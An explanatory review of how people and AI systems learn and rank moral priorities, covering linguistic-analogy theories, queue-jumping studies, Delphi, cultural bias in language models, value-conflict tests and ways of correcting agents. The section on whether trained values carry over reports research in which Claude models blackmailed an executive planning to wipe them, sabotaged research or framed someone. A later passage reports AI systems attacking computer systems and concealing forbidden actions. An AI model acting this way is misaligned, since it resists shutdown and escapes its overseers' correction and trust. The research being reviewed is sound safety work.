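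Mikhail argues that people must have principles that generate moral judgments, not just a set of stored verdicts, because they can judge an endless variety of new cases. He also argues that part of this knowledge must be innate, because children acquire the principles from very limited evidence.

One proposed principle prohibits *intentional battery*, the legal term for deliberately making harmful or unwanted contact with someone. Another is the *principle of double effect*, which can permit an act that causes harm as a side effect, but not one that uses the harm as a means. Together they explain why many people facing a trolley problem would pull the lever but not push a bystander, even when either act would kill one person and save five. A ranking learner that used only the number of deaths could not distinguish these cases.

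Mikhail says that the evidence offers "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty and that none of it is conclusive. *Against the Linguistic Analogy* (Martin, 2012) argues that the evidence counts against one. Men and women differ in some of their moral judgments, people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group, and a minority of people disagree with the usual verdicts on trolley cases. Martin concludes that either the theory has the wrong principles or people have no shared moral grammar. The second possibility would also undermine the argument from children's limited evidence, because if adults have no shared grammar, there is no need to explain how children acquire one.

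Ranked constraints offer a partial reply, since people could share the same constraints but rank them differently. Jones explores this idea through kinship terms, which group relatives differently across languages. English, for example, has one word for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while Latin had two. Two shared constraints could explain this difference, one in favour of separating the two sides of the family and one in favour of using few words. English would rank the second higher, and Latin the first. Jones finds that Optimality Theory seems to account for variation in kinship terms, and suggests more tentatively that it could do the same for marriage rules, as part of a "moral grammar".

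If Jones is right, a child learning marriage rules would face the kind of problem that constraint demotion solves. But a pattern across societies doesn't show how any child learned the rules of their own society. As with word stress, the analysis would also need to rule out some conceivable marriage systems to be very informative.

### Learning rules from examples

Other researchers think ordinary statistical learning can explain much of what looks innate. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues base their account in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* on the *size principle*, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. When a narrow and a broad hypothesis both fit the examples, a learner should prefer the narrow one, and prefer it more strongly as such examples accumulate, because if the broad one were true, it would be a coincidence that all the examples fell within the narrow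 one.

Suppose a child sees four people get into trouble for breaking the same rule, and all four belong to the same group, out of two groups of equal size. If the rule applied to everyone and both groups broke it equally often, the chance of seeing only members of that group would be one in 16. If the rule applied only to that group, the child would be certain to see only its members. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1, even though nobody has said the other group is exempt. This reasoning works only if the child could have seen the other group break the rule, so a child who never meets its members learns nothing about whether the rule applies to them.

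Partington and colleagues tested whether people use statistical evidence to infer whom a rule applies to. In the study, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight saw members of one of two unfamiliar groups break an invented rule. Participants then judged whether the rule applied only to that group or to others as well. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence, while the five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence.

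Many psychologists had assumed that people have a tribal bias that leads them to assume a group's rules apply only to that group. In this experiment, adults and children chose the broader rule more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. The result is evidence against a tribal bias, but it also shows that people don't rely on the statistics alone. The youngest children's answers are also a problem for the theory, because children learn many rules before they are seven.

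A similar dispute concerns the difference between doing something and allowing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier experiment in which participants saw a single example of someone breaking a rule by intentionally causing an outcome, and concluded that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not letting it happen. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules they know work this way and expect new ones to do the same, so the bias need not be innate. An agent with the same expectation might think No-harm only forbids causing injuries, in which case the woman who walks past the injured stranger doesn't break it.

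In these experiments, participants had to work out what a rule covers and whom it binds, but not which of two rules takes priority. Statistical learning could therefore help supply the list of constraints that constraint demotion assumes, but the experiments don't show how people learn to rank them.

### When people think a rule may be broken

If people have a fixed order of priority, it should help to predict when they will let someone break a rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, asked about the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined one place, which was a deli, an airport security line or a single bathroom, and judged whether various people could go ahead without waiting. There were 25 cases in all, including these:

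| Person who wants to skip the queue | Approximate share who approved |
|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| A diner who dropped a spoon and needs another | 85% |
| A passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| A diner who wants more tap water | 56% |
| A diner who wants to buy another soda | 31% |
| A customer with questions about next week's catering order | 31% |
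| A customer who wants a sandwich | 21% |
| A passenger whose flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

An absolute rule against jumping the queue can't explain these answers. Neither can a rule that people may go ahead unless they want what everyone else is queuing for. The second rule would let the customer with the catering questions go first but make the diabetic wait to buy sugar.

Participants also estimated how each case would affect the person jumping the queue, various people in it, and the whole queue, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The worse they thought the effects would be, the less likely they were to approve. Their estimates of what would happen if everyone did it had the strongest link with their judgments. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) had already found that adults reason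 this way without prompting, and that children's judgments follow a comparable pattern.

Among people judging the same case, estimates of how much the queue-jumper would gain had little effect on their judgments. Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered only how much others would lose. But that is hard to reconcile with how differently participants judged the diabetic and the customer who wants a sandwich. More likely, people broadly agreed about how much each person needed to go first, so small differences in their estimates had little effect.

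To represent these judgments, Awad and colleagues extended *CP-nets*, an existing tool for recording preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white with meat. In their example, John never lets anyone go ahead of him at an airport. In other places, he lets people go ahead when he is on time but not when he is late.

The *SEP-net* has three layers: the facts of the situation, a person's estimates of the consequences, and the final judgment. The facts can affect the judgment directly, which represents following a rule without much thought, or through the estimates, which represents deliberation. In the simpler of two versions, the model looks up how most people with a similar estimate judged the same case, for each of the person's estimates. It then takes the majority of these results and uses the location to break ties.

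This model correctly predicted 78.7% of the judgments, the same as XGBoost and more than three other standard machine-learning methods did. This is only a modest improvement on always guessing the majority's answer to each case, which would be right about 72% of the time based on the study's approval rates. The model also requires a person's estimates to predict their judgment, and an agent watching a queue wouldn't have them.

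### Rules as shortcuts to agreement

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why people allow exceptions to rules. They regard rules as shortcuts that usually give a good answer without much thought. When a rule seems to give a bad answer, people may imagine what everyone affected would agree to if they could discuss it, a process called *virtual bargaining*. For example, an employee who has spent all Friday helping a supervisor with an emergency can reasonably hand in a weekly report late, because the supervisor would surely agree to it.

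Their experiments use strange cases so that participants can't rely on familiar exceptions. In one, a stranger offers a man named Hank a large sum of money to paint his neighbour's house blue, and the neighbour isn't there to discuss it. The researchers report that neither rules nor outcomes alone can explain people's judgments, and that virtual bargaining sometimes can.

People may also switch methods depending on what is at stake. *Resource-rational moral judgment* tested whether people follow general rules when little is at stake and think harder when more is, and reported an effect in the predicted direction. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) responds to a broader version of this theory, arguing that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. If the stakes matter, an agent that has only watched people make minor decisions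 may have learned their shortcuts rather than the priorities they would follow in an emergency.

### Learning an order that changes with the situation

Suppose a learner expects one stable ranking of two constraints, one in favour of making people wait their turn and one in favour of helping people in a hurry. At the airport John refuses to let a late passenger through, so the learner ranks waiting first. At the deli he lets a hurried customer go ahead, so it ranks helping first. Constraint demotion can't find a single ranking that fits both choices, but they are consistent once the learner takes the location and the time into account.

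One solution is to learn a separate ranking for each kind of situation. This would also fit an example from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in which a parent may usually favour their own child but must treat all the children equally when supervising a school trip. But learning separate rankings requires much more evidence. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation give 1,024 combinations, and a learner with four constraints may need up to six informative comparisons for each. The learner would also have no ranking for a combination it had never seen.

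The other solution is to keep one ranking and describe the constraints more precisely. If preventing serious harm always comes before waiting one's turn, the same ranking covers both the diabetic and the customer who wants a sandwich, because only the diabetic is in danger. Ranked constraints were designed to handle exceptions of this kind, so the queue study doesn't refute a fixed ranking. The even split over tap water doesn't refute one either, since half the participants could have one stable ranking and half another. To test this, researchers would have to check whether each person's answers fit a single ranking across all the cases.

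An agent that meets contradictory choices should therefore look for a difference between the situations before it decides that people are inconsistent or that its ranking is wrong. It could ask John why the airport is different, and he could say that he is worried about security. Virtual bargaining is harder to accommodate, because whether a supervisor would accept a late report depends on what she wants that week. The agent would need to know this even if it knew the exact order of the office's rules.

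## What language models pick up from recorded human judgments

People write a great deal about when it is acceptable to hand in a report late, jump a queue or break a promise. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from this writing and are the largest working example of systems that absorb values from human records. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict how each passage in an enormous collection of text continues. That text may include the woman's apology to her colleague, a news report about the accident, and a letter to an advice column about a friend who is always late, but the model never sees the woman stop for the injured stranger.

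Reading has some advantages over watching as a way to learn priorities. People who write about a choice often mention the option they rejected and the rule they broke, both of which an onlooker has to guess. They also discuss conflicts that rarely happen. But people write more about surprising conduct than ordinary conduct and may make themselves sound better than they are, and some groups write far more than others. A lot of the text is fiction, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue a villain's speech as well as a judge's.

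Developers then train the model further using human raters' comparisons of its answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and some developers add written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its principles a constitution.

This later training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, think it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AI systems, including science fiction. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it had little other guidance for situations where it could act through software tools.

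### A model trained on moral judgments

Researchers trained the language model Delphi specifically to predict people's moral judgments. It takes a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a verdict, in this case "it's bad". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, reports that the training data contained 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, which the researchers took from existing collections of crowdworkers' answers. Most of these crowdworkers were white, educated Americans, according to the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

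Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8% of situations that were not in its training data. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% once its prompt included some sample judgments, so part of the gap may come from not knowing how these crowdworkers label situations. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training data.

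Delphi's verdicts imply an order of priority. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. By the same reasoning as in constraint demotion, saving a child comes before sparing a bear, which comes before pleasing a child. The researchers wrote 259 situations that add details like these to simple acts. When a detail changed people's verdict, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

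Delphi does worse on trade-offs that people seldom bother to judge. Jiang and colleagues give the example of genocide that creates jobs. People can see at once that the harm far outweighs the benefit, but Delphi may get this wrong. Its training data contained few trade-offs of this kind, presumably because few people would think to ask about them. The models that learned from drivers' judgments had a similar weakness when they rated hitting a pedestrian above hitting a vehicle. Some of a community's firmest priorities may be so obvious to its members that they rarely appear in the data.

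To deal with this, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system. It splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part, adds verdicts from ten moral principles written by people, and looks for the most consistent overall answer. The extra principles make the system easier to inspect and control, but they have to come from a source other than the crowd.

Delphi also picked up prejudices. The researchers gave it about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as the statement that poor people have the right to own property. It rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor, homeless or lower-class people. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, it rejected only 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both how the world is and how people think it ought to be, and the word "should"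 could change which of these its answers reflected. An agent learning a community's priorities needs to distinguish the two.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the original paper, questions whether all of these are moral judgments. Delphi's outputs include that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The reply also doubts that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Jiang and colleagues defend their broad selection by citing psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral rules and social conventions. That may justify including table manners, but hardly allergies. An agent that can't tell imprudence from wrongdoing might treat a person's careless choice of food as evidence about their morals.

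### Whose values the answers resemble

The people whose judgments trained Delphi were at least a known group. Nobody can list the people whose writing shaped a general-purpose model, so researchers compare its answers with surveys. Technical reports often compare language models with "human" performance, and in *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked which humans that meant. They compared models' answers to psychological measures with large cross-cultural collections of human answers. The models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance weakened as cultural distance from those societies grew, with a reported correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

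Newer models still lean the same way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for ten countries, in seven languages. It compared 840 answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their moral, social and political views. The answers were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey results. The gap was 0.82 points for India and 1.85 for Nigeria.

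For Japan the bias went in the opposite direction, by 0.43 points, because the models reproduced a traditional stereotype of the country instead of how Japanese people now answer the survey. A model that learns about a society from texts may be learning what outsiders say about it. The individualist bias was also stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work, so a developer couldn't remove it by making every answer a little more collectivist.

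Telling a model which country to answer for only partly aligns its answers with that country's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on a map that groups countries by their survey results. When models were prompted to answer as a "typical person", their answers landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's position, but they consistently fell short of it.

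Changing the language isn't a reliable substitute. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one multilingual model's moral evaluations varied between languages, but the variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. In the audit of ten countries, using the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's.

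Models' answers also vary much less than people's do. If six in ten people in a town put promises before orders and four in ten do the opposite, a model that always gives the more common answer is right about the typical resident but hides the disagreement. An agent that relied on the model would learn only the majority's ranking.

The surveys are an imperfect standard too. The latest wave of the World Values Survey dates from 2017–2022, according to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), so some of the gap could reflect real changes since then. Also, someone who says in a survey that both safety and freedom are important hasn't said which they would give up if the two conflicted.

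### Priorities in value conflicts

Researchers present a model with conflicts between values to find out which it would give up. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They used ten values from a theory by the psychologist Schwartz, such as security, tradition and self-direction, and 12 pairs of opposing values. In one scenario, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. Each model answered 1,440 questions. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed a value, and its scores matched those of human judges about as closely as the judges' scores matched one another.

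When the questions were neutral, GPT-5.2 ranked security first, then universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), then benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to). Qwen3-Max ranked the same three values highest, but in a different order. Both models ranked power and pleasure lowest.

These orders are weaker than the rankings constraint demotion produces. None of the 12 pairs compares security with universalism, and no third value is paired with both, so their positions depend on how strongly the model expressed each in unrelated conflicts. GPT-5.2 may well put universalism above security when it has to choose between them.

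The order of the models' values also changes with the setting. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' answers in conflicts with their ratings of abstract statements about values. Tradition and benevolence ranked higher in the conflicts than in the ratings for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine. The researchers then added pressure with a prompt that demanded an immediate, binding choice and warned that delay would cause a systemic failure. Security rose for all ten models, while tradition fell for nine. At least for Qwen3-Max, the presence of pressure mattered more than its wording, since the model's priorities shifted in similar ways under three versions of the prompt (an average correlation of 0.84).

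Roles had a more predictable effect. Models favoured security when told to argue as a security official and privacy when told to argue as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, answers expressed the value more strongly than neutral answers did when the role supported it, and less strongly when the role opposed it. Zhang and colleagues also told two models to treat one value as supreme, and that value ranked first every time, even when it was power.

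The researchers conclude that a model's expressed priorities are easy to redirect. This is true of its answers, but a model that plays a part on request needn't have changed its priorities, just as a lawyer who argues for a client hasn't changed her own values. Some values also held up when the researchers invited criticism of them. All ten models remained neutral or favourable towards self-direction and universalism, though they turned against power, pleasure and tradition.

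Whether a model's choices match its stated priorities depends heavily on how researchers question it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. They asked each model which of two values matters more in the abstract, then had it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and compared how the values ranked in each test. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

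For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model always had to pick a side. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because its weak preferences dropped out of the comparison. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models declined so often that too few choices remained to build a ranking.

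Even when asked about values in the abstract, the models answered "equal" or "depends" at least 48% of the time, and some did so every time. An agent with a strict ranking of these values would never need either answer. But people judging a queue also decided case by case, letting the diabetic through and making the customer who wanted a sandwich wait. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) adds that many of the value conflicts models face have no established answer even after centuries of moral philosophy. "Depends" may therefore be the most accurate reply. A test that forbids it will produce a complete order whether or not the model has one, much as constraint demotion fills in priorities that its examples don't establish.

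Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own professed order of values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then followed that order more closely, but many followed it less closely, and Claude models consistently got worse. Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values and only 4% with six. So models readily put one value first when told to, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but have trouble applying a long list of priorities. An agent that had learned a community's ranking would need to apply such a list.

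All of these tests examine what models write about imaginary cases. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) comes closer to conduct because it observed agents that operate software for users, for instance to shop. In their reasoning, the agents named the relevant value and identified which options served it, such as a family-owned business for tradition. They then often chose whatever was convenient and easy to justify, especially when the screen showed discounts or promotion badges. Their purchases therefore often implied that they ranked convenience above tradition, even though their reasoning implied the reverse.

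### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

A developer who wants a model to act on certain priorities can train it on examples of the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues tested how far this works. In one of their tests, the model reads company emails showing that an executive who is about to wipe the model is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of trials on average.

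The researchers generated about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaves well, and trained the model on them. They also tried versions in which the AI discusses the ethics of its situation before acting well. Finally, they wrote conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

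| Training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in cases like the tests | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

A separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct gave a more useful comparison. Training on cases like the tests had improved test scores but not audit results, and the model trained on advice did best in the audit. Anthropic had seen something similar in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

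Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. Their comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the reasons, though. Before training on the advice, they had Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution, and the rate of misconduct was 1% with this step and 19% without it. The rewriting presumably improved the reasons, but it may also have changed what the AI recommended.

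The researchers also trained a model on texts explaining Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" somewhat differently, so they had not fully adopted the character the texts describe.

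In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly that examples don't fully determine the values a model learns. Before giving models examples of good behaviour, they trained them on documents discussing a *model spec*, a developer's statement of how a model should behave. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specs.

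People, too, can draw different lessons from the same examples. Suppose two new employees watch colleagues refuse a hundred orders to deceive clients. One has read that the company puts honesty first, and the other that it fears lawsuits. They will agree about the next such order, but they may disagree about a lie that would never reach court.

Constraint demotion avoids some of this because it has so few rules to choose from. After the four choices in the worked example, it predicts that people will rank No-deceit above Obey everywhere, since its list contains nothing narrower than "do not deceive". A language model can also represent "refuse when a manager asks for a false email to a client", and any number of other narrow rules. The size principle favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples, so thousands of similar refusals would be evidence for the narrow rule over the general one.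 This may partly explain why Claude learned so little from 10,000 cases that closely resembled the tests.

If so, more varied examples should help, and some evidence suggests they do. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need, along with more varied background instructions, to training conversations about harmful requests. With these additions, the model's conduct in the tests improved somewhat faster.

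None of this has solved the problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the better results from May, which came mostly from older or smaller models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful conduct in situations they didn't test.

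Checking whether a model has learned the right reasons is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So a model could say it refused a request out of honesty when it refused for another reason.

An agent that learns a community's priorities from examples alone should therefore expect to get some of them wrong in unfamiliar situations, even if it predicts familiar choices well. Learning the reasons behind the choices would help, but the reasons in Anthropic's experiments came from principles that the company had written, and value learning was supposed to spare people from writing principles. People in a community do sometimes explain their choices. The shop assistant who revealed the defect might say that the customer had a right to know, or that she would have returned the item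 anyway. The first explanation suggests honesty and the second convenience, and the agent couldn't tell which applied from the choice alone. It would still have to allow for people who give whichever reason sounds best.

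## Correcting an agent whose choice is judged wrong

Suppose an office has an AI assistant that talks to everyone who works there. Rosa tells it that she has applied for a job elsewhere, and it promises not to tell anyone. Karim asks it whether Rosa is planning to leave, and it says no. When Karim finds out, he and several others object that the assistant lied to keep a promise.

The people objecting may all agree that the agent did wrong and still not know why. It may have ranked Keep-promises above No-deceit, or overlooked the option of replying that it doesn't discuss colleagues' plans. It may have misread the situation, for instance by treating "no" as true because Rosa had applied but not decided. It may have had no constraint against deceit. Or it may have followed the office's priorities correctly, and the objectors may be a minority who reject them.

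Constraint demotion, which lowers any constraint that the wanted action violates and the chosen one doesn't, can repair just one of these faults.

| Fault | What the assistant compares | What demotion does | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | Truth breaks Keep-promises, lie breaks No-deceit | Moves Keep-promises below No-deceit | Nothing more |
| Missed option | Declining breaks nothing, lie breaks No-deceit | Nothing | A longer list of options |
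| Misread situation | Truth breaks Keep-promises, lie breaks nothing | Gets stuck | A correct description of its answer |
| Missing constraint | Truth breaks Keep-promises, lie breaks nothing | Gets stuck | A new constraint |
| Critics reject the office's ranking | Truth breaks Keep-promises, lie breaks No-deceit | Moves Keep-promises below No-deceit | Evidence of what others think |

If a lie seems to an assistant to break no rule, no ranking of its rules would favour the truth over the lie. The assistant can then conclude that the error isn't in its ranking, but it can't tell whether it lacks a rule against deceit or has one and failed to apply it.

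Dissenting critics cause more trouble, because their corrections look exactly like corrections of a wrong ranking. The assistant would lower Keep-promises in its ranking to satisfy Karim, and would then break promises that most of the office wants it to keep.

"That was wrong" is therefore too little to go on. The assistant needs to know what people wanted instead, and preferably why.

### Adding a missing constraint

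*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that can detect that its list of moral considerations is too short. The program learns principles from cases on which ethicists agree. An ethicist rates in whole numbers how far each of two options satisfies or violates each duty, and decides which option is better. The program starts with a principle that accepts every option as preferable to every other. It then raises the principle's minimum scores until the principle no longer accepts the choices the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a choice the ethicist approved, the program adds another clause to cover it.

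Suppose the only duty on the list is to keep promises. Declining to discuss Rosa's plans keeps the promise, and so does lying about them. The ethicist judges declining to be better than revealing the secret, but revealing it to be better than lying. The two comparisons have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, so the program reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in a duty that isn't on the list, or in how strongly a listed duty applies. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by adding a duty not to deceive.

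Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. It should do so if the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, for example, but not if the driver is speeding to a hospital. From six such cases the program derived a principle with five clauses, any one of which is enough to make an option preferable. One clause requires only that the option be better at keeping the car in its lane, and another only that it be better at protecting people from imminent harm. So if staying in the lane would mean hitting a pedestrian and the alternative is to swerve, under the principle each option is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle. A verdict on the pedestrian case would force the program to narrow the clause about lanes, but somebody would have to think of that case first.

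Five ethicists tested the program by answering 28 questions from four fields, including driving and medication reminders. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with all 28 of the program's answers. Without that person, the rate falls to 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so the test is weak evidence that its principles extend to new cases.

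### Deciding what counts as deceit

Once "do not deceive" is on the list, the assistant still has to work out what the words cover. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that programmers can settle the meaning of a moral term in three ways, all of which go wrong. If they define it strictly, the machine will apply it mechanically. If they leave it flexible, the machine may find loopholes. If they let the machine learn the meaning from human behaviour, it will probably reproduce people's moral failures, and magnify them because it is more capable.

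Arvan illustrates the first two problems with the film *I, Robot*. A robot rescues a detective instead of a child because the detective is slightly more likely to survive, and a supercomputer reinterprets a law against harming humans as a reason to enslave them for their own good.

The office assistant could go wrong in each of these ways. A strict rule against stating falsehoods would let it tell Karim that Rosa "has never mentioned leaving in a meeting", which is true but misleading. With a looser rule, it might reason that Karim had no right to the information, so keeping it from him by any means wasn't deceit. If it learned the term from how people in the office excuse their white lies, it might conclude that most lies don't count.

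Arvan is right that a better ranking wouldn't help here, because an assistant could put No-deceit first and still mislead Karim. The argument is less convincing against an agent that learns from objections. People often criticise conduct by a higher standard than they live by, so the agent needn't learn all their failings. Each objection to a misleading answer also clarifies a little what "deceive" means. Arvan's own solution is similar. People settle what moral terms require by imagining different pasts and futures and then negotiating with one another, and Arvan expects machines could do this more reliably. The drawback of relying on objections is that they come only after the agent has found the loophole.

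### Corrections that come with reasons

In a master's thesis, Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that learns both its rules and their order from feedback. Each rule links a fact to an obligation, such as "if somebody is in the water, rescue them". The agent starts with no rules. When it does wrong, a *moral judge* names the obligation it neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent then updates its rules:

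1. If it doesn't have a rule linking that fact to that obligation, it adds one.
2. It ranks this rule above every rule it was acting on at the time.
3. It fills in what follows, so that if A outranks B and B outranks C, A outranks C.

When two rules conflict and neither has priority over the other, the agent picks one at random. Eventually it makes the choice the judge rejects, and it learns the priority from the correction.

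The agent had to deliver packages across a narrow bridge in a small simulated world. People sometimes fell into the river, and the agent could knock others off the bridge as it crossed. The judge, which was also a program, taught it to put rescuing people above not pushing them. In 1,000 test runs, the agent delivered every package and rescued someone in all 631 runs in which anybody ended up in the water. The two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and the agent pushed somebody in 44 times. It had learned the judge's priority perfectly, including that it should push someone when a rescue required it, which many people would question.

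The second step can add rankings that the correction does not support. Unlike constraint demotion, it lowers every rule the agent was acting on, whether or not that rule conflicted with the correct choice. If the office assistant had been following a rule about politeness when it lied to Karim, the correction would place honesty above politeness, even though the assistant could have told the truth just as politely.

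Dargasz's experiments also reveal a fault missing from the table above. Like some of the agents in MoralityGym, the agent had the right rules in the right order but followed them badly. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but it had only learned not to bump into people, because its training penalised nothing else. The judge kept objecting, and the agent disregarded the objections because it already had the rule and the priority. It would have needed new training in how to follow the rule.

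In another test, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. An agent that had practised its route without the rule against pushing kept trying to enter the blocked bridge once the rule applied, and never delivered a package. An agent that had practised with the rule took the other bridge and succeeded every time. So if people correct an agent's priorities after it has learned its job, it may have to relearn parts of the job.

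*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into parts, which makes such faults easier to find. A *moral module* works out which kinds of action are permissible. A *decision-making module*, which could be a language model, chooses among them to pursue the agent's goal. A *guard* blocks any action that falls outside the permitted kinds. A *moral advisor*, such as a user or a committee of experts, identifies the wrong action, the kind of action expected instead and the reason. The moral module has a record of what it permitted, so it can check whether it permitted the wrong things or the other two parts failed to follow its limits.

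One example is an imaginary AI therapist with two rules. It must protect private information and follow the patient's wishes, which take priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. His location is private, so the therapist does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule to report such risks, which outranks privacy.

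Then the patient sends the same message and asks the therapist not to intervene. The correction ranked reporting above privacy but didn't rank it against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits either course. The decision-making module has to choose, and it may pick whichever best serves its goal. The moral module is cautious in that it doesn't add a priority nobody taught it, but this leaves a decision about someone's life to the part of the system built to pursue goals. The advisor could settle the matter with another correction, but it might come too late.

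Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations, one of which uses language models, but they have not yet done a full evaluation. They plan to include tests of whether the system can incorporate advice from real human overseers.

### Changing weights instead of ranks

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit give each reason a numerical weight that other facts can increase, reduce or cancel. In their example, a man has promised his mother that he will eat a piece of cake, but his hungry niece wants it. She stole a toy earlier, which counts against giving her the cake, but she regrets it, which makes the theft count for less. With the weights they assume, eating the cake and giving it away both total 4, so he may do either. If his mother then releases him from the promise, its weight drops from 2 to zero, and he ought to give the cake away.

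Facts that cancel a reason affect how an error should be diagnosed. Suppose Rosa had told the assistant that morning that it no longer needed to keep her secret. Karim's objection would still be right, but the lesson would be that a release cancels a promise. A ranking learner that overlooked the release would lower Keep-promises instead, and would then break promises that were still in force.

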